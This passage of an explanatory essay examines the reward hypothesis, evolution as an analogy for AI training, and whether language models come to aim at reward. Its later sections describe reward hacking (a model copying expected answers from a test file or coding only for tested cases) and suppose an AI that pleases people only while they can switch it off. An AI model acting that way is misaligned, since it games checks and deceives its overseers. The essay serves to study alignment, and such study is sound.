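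No fine for damage makes the coin toss the single best choice. If the fine per parcel is worth fewer than 10 deliveries, driving fast every day scores highest, and if it is worth more than 10, driving slowly does. At exactly 10, all three score the same, so the courier has no reason to keep to the limit.

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) list other ways to write down goals, several of which can express things that an ordinary reward can't. For example, one can state limits directly or use logic to say that one event must come before another. Rewards remain popular partly because they make planning and learning much easier to compute.

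Bowling and colleagues also defend the hypothesis against psychologists' evidence that people choose inconsistently, arguing that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it well. That is fair, but it means we can't simply infer a person's goal from their behavior.

### Why every behaviour maximises some reward

In 2000 the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out a problem with inferring rewards from behaviour. If the reward is the same whatever happens, every behaviour is optimal. Suppose someone gets a reward of 0 whether they press the left button, press the right button or go to sleep. Their total is 0 whatever they do, so every choice achieves the highest possible total.

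Even if constant rewards are ruled out, it is easy to invent a reward that fits the behaviour someone observes. If a person presses the left button all day, a reward of 1 for the left button and 0 for the right makes that behaviour the only optimal one. A stone rolling downhill likewise maximises a reward for obeying gravity. Silver and colleagues accept that a suitably chosen reward can encode any behaviour, but they say their own hypothesis is much stronger because it requires intelligence to arise from rewards that nobody chose for that purpose.

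This doesn't contradict what Bowling and colleagues proved. A visitor who always enters the museum by the east door and leaves by the west maximises a reward given for those two actions. The difficulty arises only when the reward also has to rank the visits she didn't make. Her goal covers those visits too, but they don't appear in a record of her behaviour.

Different rewards can also lead to the same behaviour. Abel and Ho describe a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, also aims to beat the previous day's time. If she rewards herself only for improving, her best plan is to alternate slow and fast days forever. If she also penalises herself by the same amount for getting slower, the gains and losses cancel, and her best plan is the same as it would be without the extra rewards. If she followed that plan perfectly, we couldn't tell from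 her behaviour whether she was using the extra rewards.

So "it maximises reward" is informative only if we specify what the reward is, what counts as the agent, what else the agent could have done, and over what period the rewards add up, all without looking at the behaviour we want to explain. The claim should then predict what the agent will do when circumstances change.

We can read a Go program's reward in its code, and an experimenter can control a pigeon's grain, but a squirrel's reward is less certain. If the reward depends on hunger, a squirrel that has spent years with more food than it could eat might stop burying nuts. If it kept burying them, someone could propose that burying is itself rewarding, but they would need other evidence, perhaps from the squirrel's brain. Otherwise the explanation would be circular. Sensorimotor AI's *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of RL under Evolutionary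 Light*, a report of a seminar, describes the same circularity in theories of conditioning, in which animals seek reward and reward is whatever animals seek.

Natural selection meets only part of this standard. Researchers can count offspring, but they have not agreed on what the agent is in a population, and they have no list of the actions it could have taken instead.

### The neglected agent

Even computer science has a problem with the lack of an agreed model of the agent. Abel and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning has a standard mathematical model of the environment but none of the agent. The environment is usually a Markov decision process, in which the current state contains everything needed to predict the next state and reward. The agent is just whatever solves that process. They call this neglect a "dogma", though they mean the word less harshly than it sounds.

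The second dogma in "Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning" is that learning means finding a solution and then stopping, as when a program masters backgammon. The paper recommends studying learning as adaptation instead, in which an agent keeps improving indefinitely. The third is the reward hypothesis itself. The paper doesn't reject it, but argues that researchers who write down a reward should remember which goals they have ruled out by doing so.

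Their main worry is completeness, the assumption that any two outcomes can be compared. It may be impossible to measure a walk on the beach and a good breakfast on the same scale, or happiness and justice. Being unable to compare two things is different from being indifferent between them. Someone indifferent between two jobs would take whichever offered an extra dollar, whereas someone who could not compare them might be just as stuck after the offer.

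A defender of the hypothesis can reply that an agent has to do something, and that a designer can build a reward from whatever the agent chooses. This works as engineering, but the reward then records a decision the agent made without being able to compare the options. It doesn't show that the agent already had a scale for comparing them.

### Evolution as a minimum standard

Abel and colleagues say little about what adaptation is. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, look for an answer in evolution. They quote the economist Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1956 that organisms adapt well enough to "satisfice" (settle for what is good enough) but generally do not optimise.

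On this view, evolution works largely by a minimal criterion, which an organism meets by surviving and reproducing. Programmers have built algorithms on the same principle. Every candidate that passes a simple test may reproduce, and doing better than the test requires brings no advantage. These algorithms produce many different solutions instead of converging on one. Hamidi and Deacon add that organisms escape competition by moving into new niches, and that they change their environments as they adapt to them.

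The idea explains diversity better than it explains competition. In Lenski's flasks, slow-growing cells also survived and divided, but faster ones displaced them. At the seminar, Hamidi accepted that selection improves fitness within a niche, but argued that people overlook the process that creates new niches. A new niche also appeared in the flasks, where cells that fed on citrate lived alongside cells that didn't for thousands of generations.

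Hamidi and Deacon argue that evolution breaks the completeness condition, because grass is neither better nor worse than a grasshopper, nor equally good. They conclude that no reward could capture evolution's goal. Their premise is right, but their conclusion assumes that evolution has a goal. Completeness is a condition on preferences, and evolution doesn't prefer anything. The example is better evidence that evolution has no goal than that its goal is too complicated for a reward.

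They come close to saying this themselves when they argue that evolutionary theory alone can't define an agent. Biologists trace an animal's rewards to the needs of its body, and those needs to evolution. But evolution requires things that already maintain and copy themselves, so it can't explain how such things began.

To explain that, Hamidi and Deacon turn to physics and chemistry. A candle flame keeps its shape for hours, but only by using up the wax it depends on. Terrence Deacon's theory of autogenesis describes a more durable arrangement of two chemical processes, one in which molecules speed up one another's production and one in which molecules assemble into a shell. The shell keeps the first process from continuing unchecked, and the first process supplies material to rebuild the shell when it breaks. Hamidi and Deacon see this as a minimal agent because it can succeed or fail at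 keeping itself in existence without anyone else setting the standard.

They accept that this is far from enough to explain human agency, and that they haven't shown how anything similar would happen in a brain. A shell that re-forms after damage has an aim only in a very thin sense, if at all. But they do identify something that the reward hypothesis omits. We can write down a reward for anything, including a stone, so having a reward can't be what makes something an agent.

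### Keeping the body in balance

Homeostatic theories, a rival tradition in psychology and neuroscience, hold that motivation serves to keep an animal's temperature, water, salt and energy within the narrow bounds it needs. A thirsty animal drinks to correct a shortage rather than to collect as much water as it can.

Sutton told AIhub that keeping balance and maximising reward are opposites in one way. A furnace controller has an error to reduce to zero and instructions for doing so, whereas a reward maximiser has to discover what to do.

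The two ideas are also compatible. In 2014 Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed that an animal's reward is the amount by which an event brings its body closer to balance. In a simple version, the drive to drink is the square of the difference between the animal's water level and the ideal level. An animal that is 4 units short has a drive of 16. A drink of 2 units lowers the drive to 4, for a reward of 12. A second drink lowers it to 0, for a reward of 4. A third takes the animal 2 units over the ideal level and raises the drive to 4, for a reward of −4.

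This explains why the same drink becomes less and less rewarding. It also prevents the kind of cheating available to the marathon runner, because an animal that made itself thirsty would lose as much reward as it later gained by drinking. On this account, homeostasis is a theory about where rewards come from, so it doesn't refute Sutton's hypothesis.

Hamidi and Deacon agree that having several drives doesn't refute the hypothesis, since a formula can combine them into one number. But they object that some drives act as limits. An animal may need to gather food while keeping its risk of death under a limit. Like the courier, it might then do best by choosing at random, for example by foraging on a randomly chosen half of all days, and no reward makes that the single best policy.

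This depends on what kind of limit the animal faces. The courier's limit applies to an average, but an animal that overheats dies of its actual temperature that day. A reward with a very large penalty for death can express the animal's limit without breaking independence. Continuity would fail if an animal refused even the slightest extra risk of death for any amount of food, but such an animal would hardly ever leave its burrow. The objection therefore needs evidence that animals keep their average risk under a limit, which the existence of lethal conditions doesn't show.

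### The puzzle of reward

Even if a suitable reward exists for every animal, it is unclear what in the animal that reward corresponds to. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, points out that the theory requires reward to be both a signal simple enough to train a brain from birth and the thing the agent ultimately values.

One answer is that reward consists of innate signals triggered by things such as food, sex and injury. These signals are simple enough to train a brain, and they resemble the rewards in the dopamine experiments. But if they are also what people ultimately value, then science and love are only means of getting more of them, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produced the signals directly (wireheading), which most people would regard as a disaster.

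The other answer is that reward consists of achieving the things a person has come to want for their own sake, such as proving a theorem or seeing a child do well. These are plausible ultimate values, but people have to acquire them after birth, presumably by learning. In this theory, learning already requires a reward.

Sutton replies to the complaint about science and love that people may be very complicated reward maximisers in a very complicated world, and that this no more demeans them than being made of atoms does. This is a good answer to anyone who finds the theory insulting, but it doesn't explain why people would refuse the button.

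At the seminar on Hamidi and Deacon's work, David Abel drew a more useful distinction between the "breadcrumbs" that help an agent learn and an account of what its goal is. A designer could use a single number to train an agent that has to balance several goals, or several signals to train an agent with only one.

De Font-Reaulx's solution also separates the two jobs. It treats reward signals as evidence about another quantity, basic value, which the mind tries to estimate and maximise. Similarly, light on the retina helps a person judge how far away a tree is, but the judgement is about the tree, not the retina. The taste of sugar is evidence that a food is good, but other evidence also counts. Someone who reads that a doughnut has 600 calories may want it less before taking a bite.

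On this account, pressing the button would be like staring at an optical illusion. The signal would be strong, but a person who knew where it came from would ignore it. De Font-Reaulx suggests that a rational AI agent of this kind would not tamper with its reward signal either, since it would only be misleading itself. Ordinary temporal-difference learning can still find the right values if the signals are correct on average, but it won't if they are systematically misleading, as the signal from sugar is for someone whose basic value is healthy eating.

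The account explains more than either of the simpler answers, but basic value is harder to observe than grain or dopamine. De Font-Reaulx defines it as whatever quantity regulates motivation, and it need not correspond to anything in the world. Suppose a man knows that his phone is designed to hold his attention, but keeps scrolling for another hour. He may have failed to discount a misleading signal, or scrolling may have a high basic value for him. The theory fits both explanations unless there is some way to measure basic value apart from his behavior.

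## Human aims and genetic fitness

A taste for sugar once helped our ancestors find nourishing food, and today it leads people to buy doughnuts. For millions of years natural selection favoured whatever raised inclusive genetic fitness, yet people want sweets, friendship and music, and many use contraception. Some writers on AI take this as a warning that training an AI system on a score might likewise leave it wanting something other than that score.

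### The contraception argument

The argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. Natural selection favoured traits that raised our ancestors' inclusive genetic fitness.
2. People do not aim at inclusive genetic fitness. Many use contraception, for example, and want things that leave them with fewer descendants.
3. So a process can select for a score over a very long time and still produce something that doesn't aim at it.
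4. Training an AI system also strengthens whatever scores well.
5. So an AI system that scores well in training need not aim at the score, or at whatever its developers meant the score to measure.

For most of human history sex tended to lead to children, so a desire for sex had much the same effect on reproduction as a desire for children. Contraception is a useful test of what people want because it lets them have sex without having children, and many choose to. Sperm banks provide another test. A man who aimed at genetic fitness would compete for the chance to donate, but few men donate at all.

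The best-known current version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that advanced AI is likely to wipe out humanity. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* presents their chapter on evolution as an answer to the hope that developers who keep selecting for friendly responses will end up with friendly AI. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares gives the example of food. Our ancestors' enjoyment of sweet and fatty foods led them to eat healthily, until people invented fast food and Oreos. A small difference between what people pursued and what was good for them became a large one as technology improved. Soares thinks the helpfulness of today's AI systems probably won't last either.

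Soares's earlier essay *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* separates two claims. The first is that people don't literally optimise for genetic fitness and regularly trade it off against other things, which Soares hopes is uncontroversial. The second is that if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good. Someone can accept the first claim and still reject the second.

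### The outer process and the inner learner

In this argument, learning happens at two levels. Natural selection is an outer process that changes genomes over generations. Genomes help to build brains, and each brain is an inner learner that changes within a lifetime. Fitness is the score in the outer process, but brains never receive that score. They learn from rewards such as food and warmth, and genes influence how rewarding these are.

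A person's aims can therefore differ from genetic fitness in two ways. The rewards may not match fitness, as when a doughnut tastes better than a cabbage. The person may also aim at something other than the rewards, as when someone who has learned to love mathematics skips lunch to finish a proof.

In AI training, developers usually give the score to the learner directly as a reward. This removes the mismatch between score and reward, although the score may still be a poor measure of what the developers want. The learner's aims may also still differ from the reward, and *Reward Function Design* explains one way this can happen. Some reinforcement learners judge their plans with a learned value function instead of checking each plan against the true reward. Training makes the value function approximate the reward well in familiar situations, but the two differ in situations unlike those in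 training.

### Why the best reward can differ from fitness

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) used a simulation to test whether evolution would have done better to make fitness itself the reward. The simulated creature lived on a grid of 36 squares, which barriers divided into four rooms. One corner held food and another held water, and these corners changed between lifetimes. Eating kept hunger away for one step, while drinking kept thirst away for ten steps on average. The creature could not eat while it was thirsty. It gained a point of fitness for every step on which it was not hungry, and nothing for drinking.

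The creature used Q-learning, a temporal-difference method that estimates the value of each action in each situation. Its reward depended only on whether it was hungry and whether it was thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 versions of this reward over lifetimes of 75,000 steps and compared how much fitness the creatures gained.

The reward most like fitness, which paid something for not being hungry and nothing otherwise, did very badly. This was the best reward they found:

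| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Under this reward, a hungry creature loses five times as much per step when it is also thirsty. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst in this way. The size of the penalty mattered too. Creatures with some of the other rewards avoided thirst for much longer, but they cared so much about water that they ate too little.

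The thirst penalty probably helps with credit assignment. A drink raises fitness only later, after the creature has crossed the grid and eaten, whereas the penalty makes the benefit of drinking obvious at once. The penalty is useful because a lifetime is short. With unlimited experience, Q-learning would find the best policy without it.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis make the same point about engineering in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010). When an agent has limited abilities, its designer may get better results by giving it a reward that differs from the designer's own goal. So a mismatch between fitness and reward may be the best available design for an animal that can't work out the distant effects of its actions, rather than a failure of selection.

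Singh, Lewis and colleagues extend the idea to curiosity in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010). Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution probably built in a reward for exploring, just as it did for eating. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned much about where it leads, which is evidence against the theory that animals learn to enjoy exploring because it has led to food. On their account, the rewards for exploring and eating differ only in how directly each behaviour contributes to reproduction.

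These simulations support the claim that selection would produce rewards other than fitness, but they don't simulate selection, since the researchers tried every reward on their list. They also suggest how such a reward could go wrong. If the water became poisonous and each drink lowered fitness by ten points, no reward based on hunger and thirst would reflect the loss, and the creature would keep drinking.

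### Networks that evolve to learn

Selection can also shape how well an animal learns. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Vazquez (2026) evolved the starting weights of small neural networks, which are the connection strengths they have before training. They trained each network briefly by gradient descent and then scored it. The best networks passed on their starting weights with random changes, so their offspring inherited none of what their parents had learned.

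In one task, a network had to balance a pole for up to 1,000 steps. Ordinary training and ordinary evolution both produced networks that balanced it for all 1,000 steps every time. Networks from the combined process lasted about five steps, no better than untrained ones, although they chose the same direction, left or right, as the successful networks more often than chance.

In the other task, networks learned facts such as "a canary can fly". After 4,000 generations of the combined process, a network still performed badly before training, but it needed 148 rounds of training to reach a set standard, compared with 1,597 for a network that had not evolved. Selection apparently improved the networks' ability to learn the task without giving them knowledge of it.

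The journal *eLife* called *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* useful but its evidence incomplete. In the public reviews, one reviewer asks for a comparison in which networks train briefly and change at random, but without selection. Until someone runs it, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from selection. Another reviewer points out that earlier researchers had used very similar methods, and that the results may depend heavily on how long each generation trains.

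The study measures speed of learning, not aims, so it supports the two-level picture more than the contraception argument. If its result holds up, an untrained network's behaviour may also be very weak evidence of what selection has favoured.

### Evolution as a backstop

Brains learn much faster than genomes change, but Gwern argues that the slower, outer process still serves as a backstop. The inner learner is fast but may be learning the wrong thing. The outer process is wasteful, but it depends on actual outcomes such as death or bankruptcy.

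Gwern asks us to imagine running a company when the only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. Its managers make millions of decisions and get a single yes or no, so they can hardly tell which decisions were good. They do much better with internal measures, such as the number of daily users. But a company can do well on those measures while losing money, and bankruptcy removes companies that lose money for too long.

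DeepMind used both levels to train agents to play a version of the video game Quake in which teams capture each other's flags. Each agent learned within a match from rewards for events such as capturing a flag. Those rewards came often, but an agent could collect many of them and still lose. So the researchers kept a population of 30 agents and replaced those that won less with altered copies of those that won more. The copies could differ in how much reward they got for each event, so in effect the rewards evolved too, as in Singh and colleagues' account.

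Gwern explains pain in a similar way. The physician Paul Brand tried to develop gloves and socks for people who could not feel pain because of leprosy or diabetes. The devices were meant to warn them when they were about to injure themselves, but the patients ignored the warnings. When Brand's team added electric shocks, patients switched the device off, did the dangerous thing and switched it on again. Gwern concludes that pain has to be unpleasant and hard to switch off, or people would override it whenever a plan seemed good enough. Pain is a reward signal, not a measure of fitness, but it makes people consider the state of their body when they plan.

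Natural selection can keep human aims aligned with genetic fitness only if it has enough time to act. If some people inherit a stronger desire for children, selection could make that desire more common even where contraception is cheap, but this would take many generations. Yudkowsky stressed this in a 2022 essay, noting that contraception arrived alongside many other technologies, and that this happened very fast by the standards of natural selection.

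Developers could correct problems much faster than evolution does, since they can retrain or withdraw a model as soon as they discover one. This makes the human case less alarming as a guide to AI, but only if developers notice the problem and can still act on it.

### Whether training resembles evolution

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the comparison between natural selection and AI training. Evolution produces a learner but does not adjust it afterwards. When a person uses contraception, for example, natural selection does not alter that person's brain to change the habit, but gradient descent directly adjusts the network whose behaviour got a low score.

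Pope thinks that learning within a human lifetime is a better guide to AI training, although still not a very good one. The two sides therefore match up the levels differently:

| In human history | Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison | Pope's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection changes genomes | Training adjusts a network | Developers choose a network's design and training method |
| A brain learns during a lifetime | The trained network thinks and acts | Training adjusts a network |

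Pope also denies that contraception is a case of training in one environment and then acting in another, because people today grew up in modern conditions and learned from modern rewards. Ancient and modern people are like two copies of a network trained from scratch, one on old data and one on new data, so it is not surprising that they behave differently.

This objection only partly succeeds. A brain never receives its fitness, so the human case can't show what happens to a learner that receives its score directly. But some people did first encounter contraception as adults. The pill went on sale in the United States in 1960, and its first users, who had grown up without it, saw its advantages without needing a new upbringing.

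Pope's comparison also leaves open whether a learner comes to aim at its reward. The two-button learner gets its score directly but doesn't aim at it. Most people don't want to spend their lives pressing a button that produces reward signals, even though they have been getting rewards all their lives. So even if lifetime learning is the right comparison, an AI system's aims could differ from its reward.

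Defenders of the evolutionary comparison have replied that Pope asks for too close a match. They add that if an AI's aims depend on the details of its training run, that is not very reassuring, because developers keep training more capable systems on new data with new methods. They are right that the outcome is uncertain, but that uncertainty is a reason for caution whether or not the comparison with evolution holds.

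### The jump in human abilities

Pope mainly argues against a different conclusion drawn from the same history, the "sharp left turn". This is the idea that an AI's abilities will suddenly become much more general, while the methods that kept its aims acceptable stop working. Its supporters point out that human abilities grew enormously in a period too short for much genetic change.

Pope attributes the jump in human capabilities to culture. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection takes one step. Pope estimates that once people could pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they learned, culture advanced about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

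AI developers use most of their computing power to train one large model, not to test millions of designs and throw away what each one learned, so they don't have a comparable amount of wasted learning to start saving. Pope says that to repeat the human jump in the same way, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose training ignored human values, let it do about a billion times as much learning as the outer process, and never intervene.

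Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that learning systems have a general tendency to jump, and thinks that such a tendency would have made the human jump certain. If the human jump had only a 10% chance without the tendency, then by Bayes' rule, learning that it happened should raise the 30% to about 81%. But if culture made the jump certain with or without the tendency, the probability should stay at 30%.

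The argument depends on how well we understand what happened to our ancestors. Critics of Pope's account point out that animals had ways of passing on more than genes long before humans did. Young animals copy their parents, and beavers inherit dams. In parts of the monkey brain, about a tenth of the neurons fire both when the monkey does something and when it sees another do the same. These "mirror neurons" might allow a lot of copying, although neuroscientists disagree about what they do. If animals could already pass on knowledge, the lack of that ability can't be what held other animals back.

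On an alternative account, the decisive event was the start of cultural evolution, in which ideas spread, change and compete across many brains at once. This process of search could then lead to fire, language and trade. It might have begun with a small discovery rather than a gradual increase in how much people could teach one another. A process that depends on such discoveries seems more likely to advance suddenly, and something similar is hard to rule out in AI.

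Pope's supporters can answer that copying how to crack a nut is very different from passing on general knowledge, which may require language. That is plausible, but language itself could have appeared suddenly. Any explanation also has to account for the long delay between the appearance of our species, about 300,000 years ago, and the start of farming, only about 12,000 years ago. The evidence doesn't seem good enough to settle which explanation is right. This uncertainty weakens both Pope's claim that we can learn nothing from the human jump and any confident forecast based on it.

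### Whether fitness was the target

Another objection is that evolution selected for particular traits rather than for fitness, which only measures how strongly selection favours those traits.

Suppose a breeder who likes pale moths has 100 moths, carrying 120 copies of an allele for light colour and 80 of one for dark. She lets more of the pale moths breed. On average, each light allele leaves 45 copies in the breeding moths' eggs and sperm, and each dark allele leaves 32.5, so the light allele's share rises from 60% to 67.5%. The light allele has a fitness of 45, but it would be odd to say that she is breeding the moths for fitness when she is breeding them for colour. The arithmetic would be the same if birds removed the dark moths instead.

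If so, we should compare people's aims with the traits that selection favoured. Those traits include wanting sex, wanting children and wanting to look after them, and most people still want all three. People have also long limited the size of their families. Some foraging peoples, who had to carry small children from camp to camp, limited theirs by infanticide or neglect. Farmers, whose children could work, tended to have larger families. Modern parents may be weighing children against other things much as people always have.

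If people have kept the desires that selection gave them even as their abilities grew enormously, then an AI system that learned to care about human welfare might also keep caring about it as its abilities grow.

Those who think the analogy still holds accept most of these facts but reply that selection consistently favoured whichever traits helped organisms survive and reproduce. Moths, for example, became darker when trees were sooty and lighter when the trees were clean. Similarly, a Go move that beats a weak opponent may lose to a strong one, but the aim is still to win. A breeder can choose a colour first and arrange for it to succeed, whereas in the wild the surroundings determine which colour succeeds.

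They add that the argument doesn't depend on people acquiring new desires, because old desires can have different effects in new conditions. Curiosity and the fear of death are ancient, but they led people to eradicate smallpox only recently. Similarly, an AI system might please people because they can switch it off if it doesn't. If people lost that power, the same aim could lead to very different behaviour.

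The objection is right that fitness was not a target, but the contraception argument requires only that fitness was a score. The objection does expose a weakness in how people use the argument, since proving that people don't aim at fitness doesn't prove that they have lost the desires selection gave them.

The hopeful version also has a weakness. In it, developers train an AI system to care only about human welfare, but in practice they reward models for many things, such as writing code that passes tests and giving answers that users like. A model could acquire several aims this way, and in new circumstances some might matter more to it than human welfare.

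A related objection is that our ancestors could not have aimed at inclusive genetic fitness because the concept did not exist until the biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced it in 1964. Today's language models, by contrast, are trained on a great deal of text about kindness and human values, so further training could attach their aims to concepts they already have. This difference is real, but the missing concept doesn't fully explain the human case. Our ancestors understood what grandchildren were, yet selection didn't make having as many as possible their overriding aim, and they often put comfort, status or curiosity first.

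### Whether humans count as a success

Some writers deny that humans have departed from what natural selection favours. There are about eight billion people and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. On the broadest view, selection favours whatever continues to exist, whether or not it carries genes. Humans may well survive for a very long time, and could even spread to other stars, which would be a remarkable success by that standard.

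Natural selection changes how common different genetic variants are within a population, not the size of one species compared with another. The size of the human population is also not evidence that anyone aims to increase it. Better farming and medicine increased the population, but people adopted them mainly to avoid hunger and illness.

Many other standards fit our evolutionary history so far as well as the broader one does. Evolution could be a process that rewards only copies of DNA in living cells, or one that also counts DNA in accurate simulations, or counts any molecule that does the same job, or counts anything that persists. If people one day replaced their DNA with an artificial substitute, the outcome would be a success by some of these standards and a total failure by others.

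This is the problem Ng and Russell found with inferring a reward from behaviour, applied to a whole species. We can't decide whether humans are loyal to evolution's "true" goal, because evolution has no goal. Those who call humans a failure face the same difficulty if they mean that people have betrayed evolution's goal. They can still say that people don't aim at inclusive genetic fitness, because that is a claim about people.

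### What the human case can support

People use this history to support three conclusions about AI that need very different amounts of evidence. The most modest is that a system's aims *can* differ from the score that shaped it. One example is enough to show this, and humans are a good one. Applying it to AI requires only the further assumption that gradient descent doesn't rule out such a difference, which the two-button learner makes plausible. This conclusion doesn't tell us how likely a difference is or whether it would matter.

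The claim that an AI system's aims *will* differ from its score is much stronger than the claim that they *can*. Humans are only one case, and a strange one. Most other animals behave in ways that suit their fitness fairly well, at least in the environments where they evolved. To support the stronger claim, someone needs to show that several aims would earn the same reward in training, that training tends to produce one the developers didn't intend, and that the system will meet situations in which the difference affects its behavior.

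What a model has learned before reinforcement learning may matter here. Barzdukas and colleagues showed that ordinary gradient ascent can widen one option's early lead over another, even when both are rewarded equally. If something similar holds for aims, a model that usually acts from kindness at the start might come to do so more consistently, and so might one that usually acts to please the grader. We can't predict from natural selection which of these to expect, and experiments on trained models are better evidence.

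Anyone who concludes that the difference would be disastrous also has to show that the system's other aims would largely crowd out human welfare and that people couldn't correct the system. Mixed aims don't always lead to neglect. Parents who also care about their careers, for example, usually look after their children.

The claim that AI abilities will suddenly jump is separate from both claims about aims, because a system could improve very quickly without its aims changing, or improve slowly and still have the wrong aims. A forecast of a jump has to be based on a cause that operates in AI development. Pope accepts that such causes may exist and names AI systems that speed up AI research and systems that seek out their own new training data. Developers can study both directly by measuring how much the systems contribute and whether safety methods still work after each improvement.

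## Whether language models come to seek reward

We can't infer from natural selection how often an AI system will aim at the score used to train it. Language models provide more direct evidence, because researchers can compare versions from different stages of training, change what those versions believe, and see whether they behave differently.

### How reward changes a language model

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token, or piece of a word, at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in an enormous amount of existing text. This is close to supervised learning, because the text supplies the right answer. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make the model better at tasks such as writing code:

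1. The model writes several attempts at a task, choosing its tokens partly at random.
2. A grader gives each attempt a score. The grader may be a set of unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code works, or a reward model, which is another network that predicts how much people would like an answer.
3. A training program adjusts the model's weights (its parameters) so that the tokens in high-scoring attempts become more likely.
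4. The process starts again with the new weights and another task.

The adjustment is usually a refinement of the REINFORCE rule. Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and passes the tests twice. A pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, so the average reward is 0.25. Subtracting that average as a baseline gives a multiplier of 0.75 for each pass and −0.25 for each failure. Every token in a passing attempt gets the same multiplier, even those in a pointless comment. If one attempt passed because the model copied the expected answers from the test file, cheating becomes more likely too. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the developers did not intend.

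| Question | A language model in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| What varies? | The text of the model's attempts |
| What scores it? | Unit tests, a reward model or a person |
| What receives the score? | The training program, which uses it to change the weights |
| How does credit reach the parts that earned it? | Each token in an attempt gets equal credit, and the gradient shows which weights made those tokens likely |
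| What persists? | The weights |
| Does anything have the score as its aim? | Researchers disagree |

The model's input doesn't normally include its score. The grader scores an attempt after the model has finished writing it, and the next attempt comes from slightly different weights.

### What reward strengthens

Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a capable enough system trained in this way probably would not aim at reward, contrary to what many people have assumed. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting reward. On this account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and those computations are usually about the task.

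Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that were active at the time, such as recognising a can and reaching for it. The robot later discovers this and could press the button itself, but training has never strengthened a habit of trying to get the button pressed. If the robot cares about tidying, it also has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of tidying.

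Theorems show that certain reinforcement learning methods eventually find the policy with the highest possible reward. Turner replies that the theorems' conditions don't hold in the real world, where a learner that tried every action would soon destroy itself. People can avoid becoming addicted to a drug by never trying it, however rewarding it would be.

Turner also considers the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. A familiar reply is that evolution did not make people aim at genetic fitness. Another is that selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. If a robot gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as strongly as getting reward. The same problem arises with the frog that snaps at flies and dark specks.

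The argument allows for an exception. Someone who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be may strengthen that thought along with the habit of eating pizza, and so gradually come to care more about reward. Turner thought reward would rarely become an agent's main motive, because the agent would learn to care about other things first.

This argument is less convincing for language models. A robot that starts with random weights has no concept of reward for training to strengthen, whereas a language model has learned about rewards, graders and exams from text before it receives its first reward. On a coding task, it may reason that the tests probably check only a few cases, then write code that handles only those. If the code passes, training strengthens that reasoning too. Turner noted in 2022 that starting from a language model would change the initial computations, but had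 not yet analysed how.

### Biscuits and breeding

A similar argument is that we should think of reinforcement learning as selection, not as an incentive. People often compare it to giving a dog a biscuit for sitting. A closer comparison, on this view, is a breeder who asks 100 dogs to sit and breeds only from those that do. After enough generations the dogs sit on command, although none has ever had a biscuit or any reason to expect one.

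A breeder can see which dogs sit without knowing anything about their brains, but gradient descent requires calculating how each weight affected the probability of the model's output. This is more like examining one dog's brain as it sits, then adjusting the connections that made it sit.

The objection is right about how training assigns credit. Breeding a dog passes on its useless traits along with its useful ones, whereas the gradient is zero for a weight that had no effect on the output. But it doesn't follow that the model has an incentive. If someone adjusted a dog's brain the way training adjusts a model's weights, the dog would sit more often without having learned that sitting brings a reward.

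### A network that learns from its rewards

The two-button learner adjusts slowly when someone swaps the payoffs. Critics of Turner's argument point out that the same training rule can produce a network that responds much faster. If a network can see and remember the results of its recent presses, and the payoffs occasionally swap during training, it earns the most by noticing each swap and changing buttons. It can keep responding to swaps this way after its weights have stopped changing.

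For example, suppose the better button gives a reward on 80% of presses and the worse one on 20%, and there is a 1% chance that they have just swapped. If the network keeps pressing the button that was better, a press without a reward is four times as likely if the buttons have swapped, so each such failure multiplies the odds of a swap by four. The odds start at 1 to 99, and four failures in a row bring them to 256 to 99, so the network should now try the other button. REINFORCE can produce a network that behaves as if it reasoned this way, although REINFORCE itself doesn't reason about swaps.

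Turner limited the argument to model-free methods, which learn a policy without building a model of the environment. This example shows that the network can build such a model for itself, so the limit does little to protect the argument. Conversely, a system that plans may do better to turn its plans into simple habits, because planning takes a lot of computation. So we can't tell from the training method alone whether the trained network will aim at reward.

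Unlike the network in this example, a language model usually doesn't get its rewards as input. But it often sees something closely related to its reward, such as the results of tests it runs on its own code, and it can respond by changing its approach within a single task.

### Different motives with the same reward

If several motives would produce the same behaviour in training, reward can't distinguish between them. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, base a general account on this. In their model, a computation inside an AI system gains influence when the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. They illustrate this with a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. Three kinds of motive could earn the highest possible reward:

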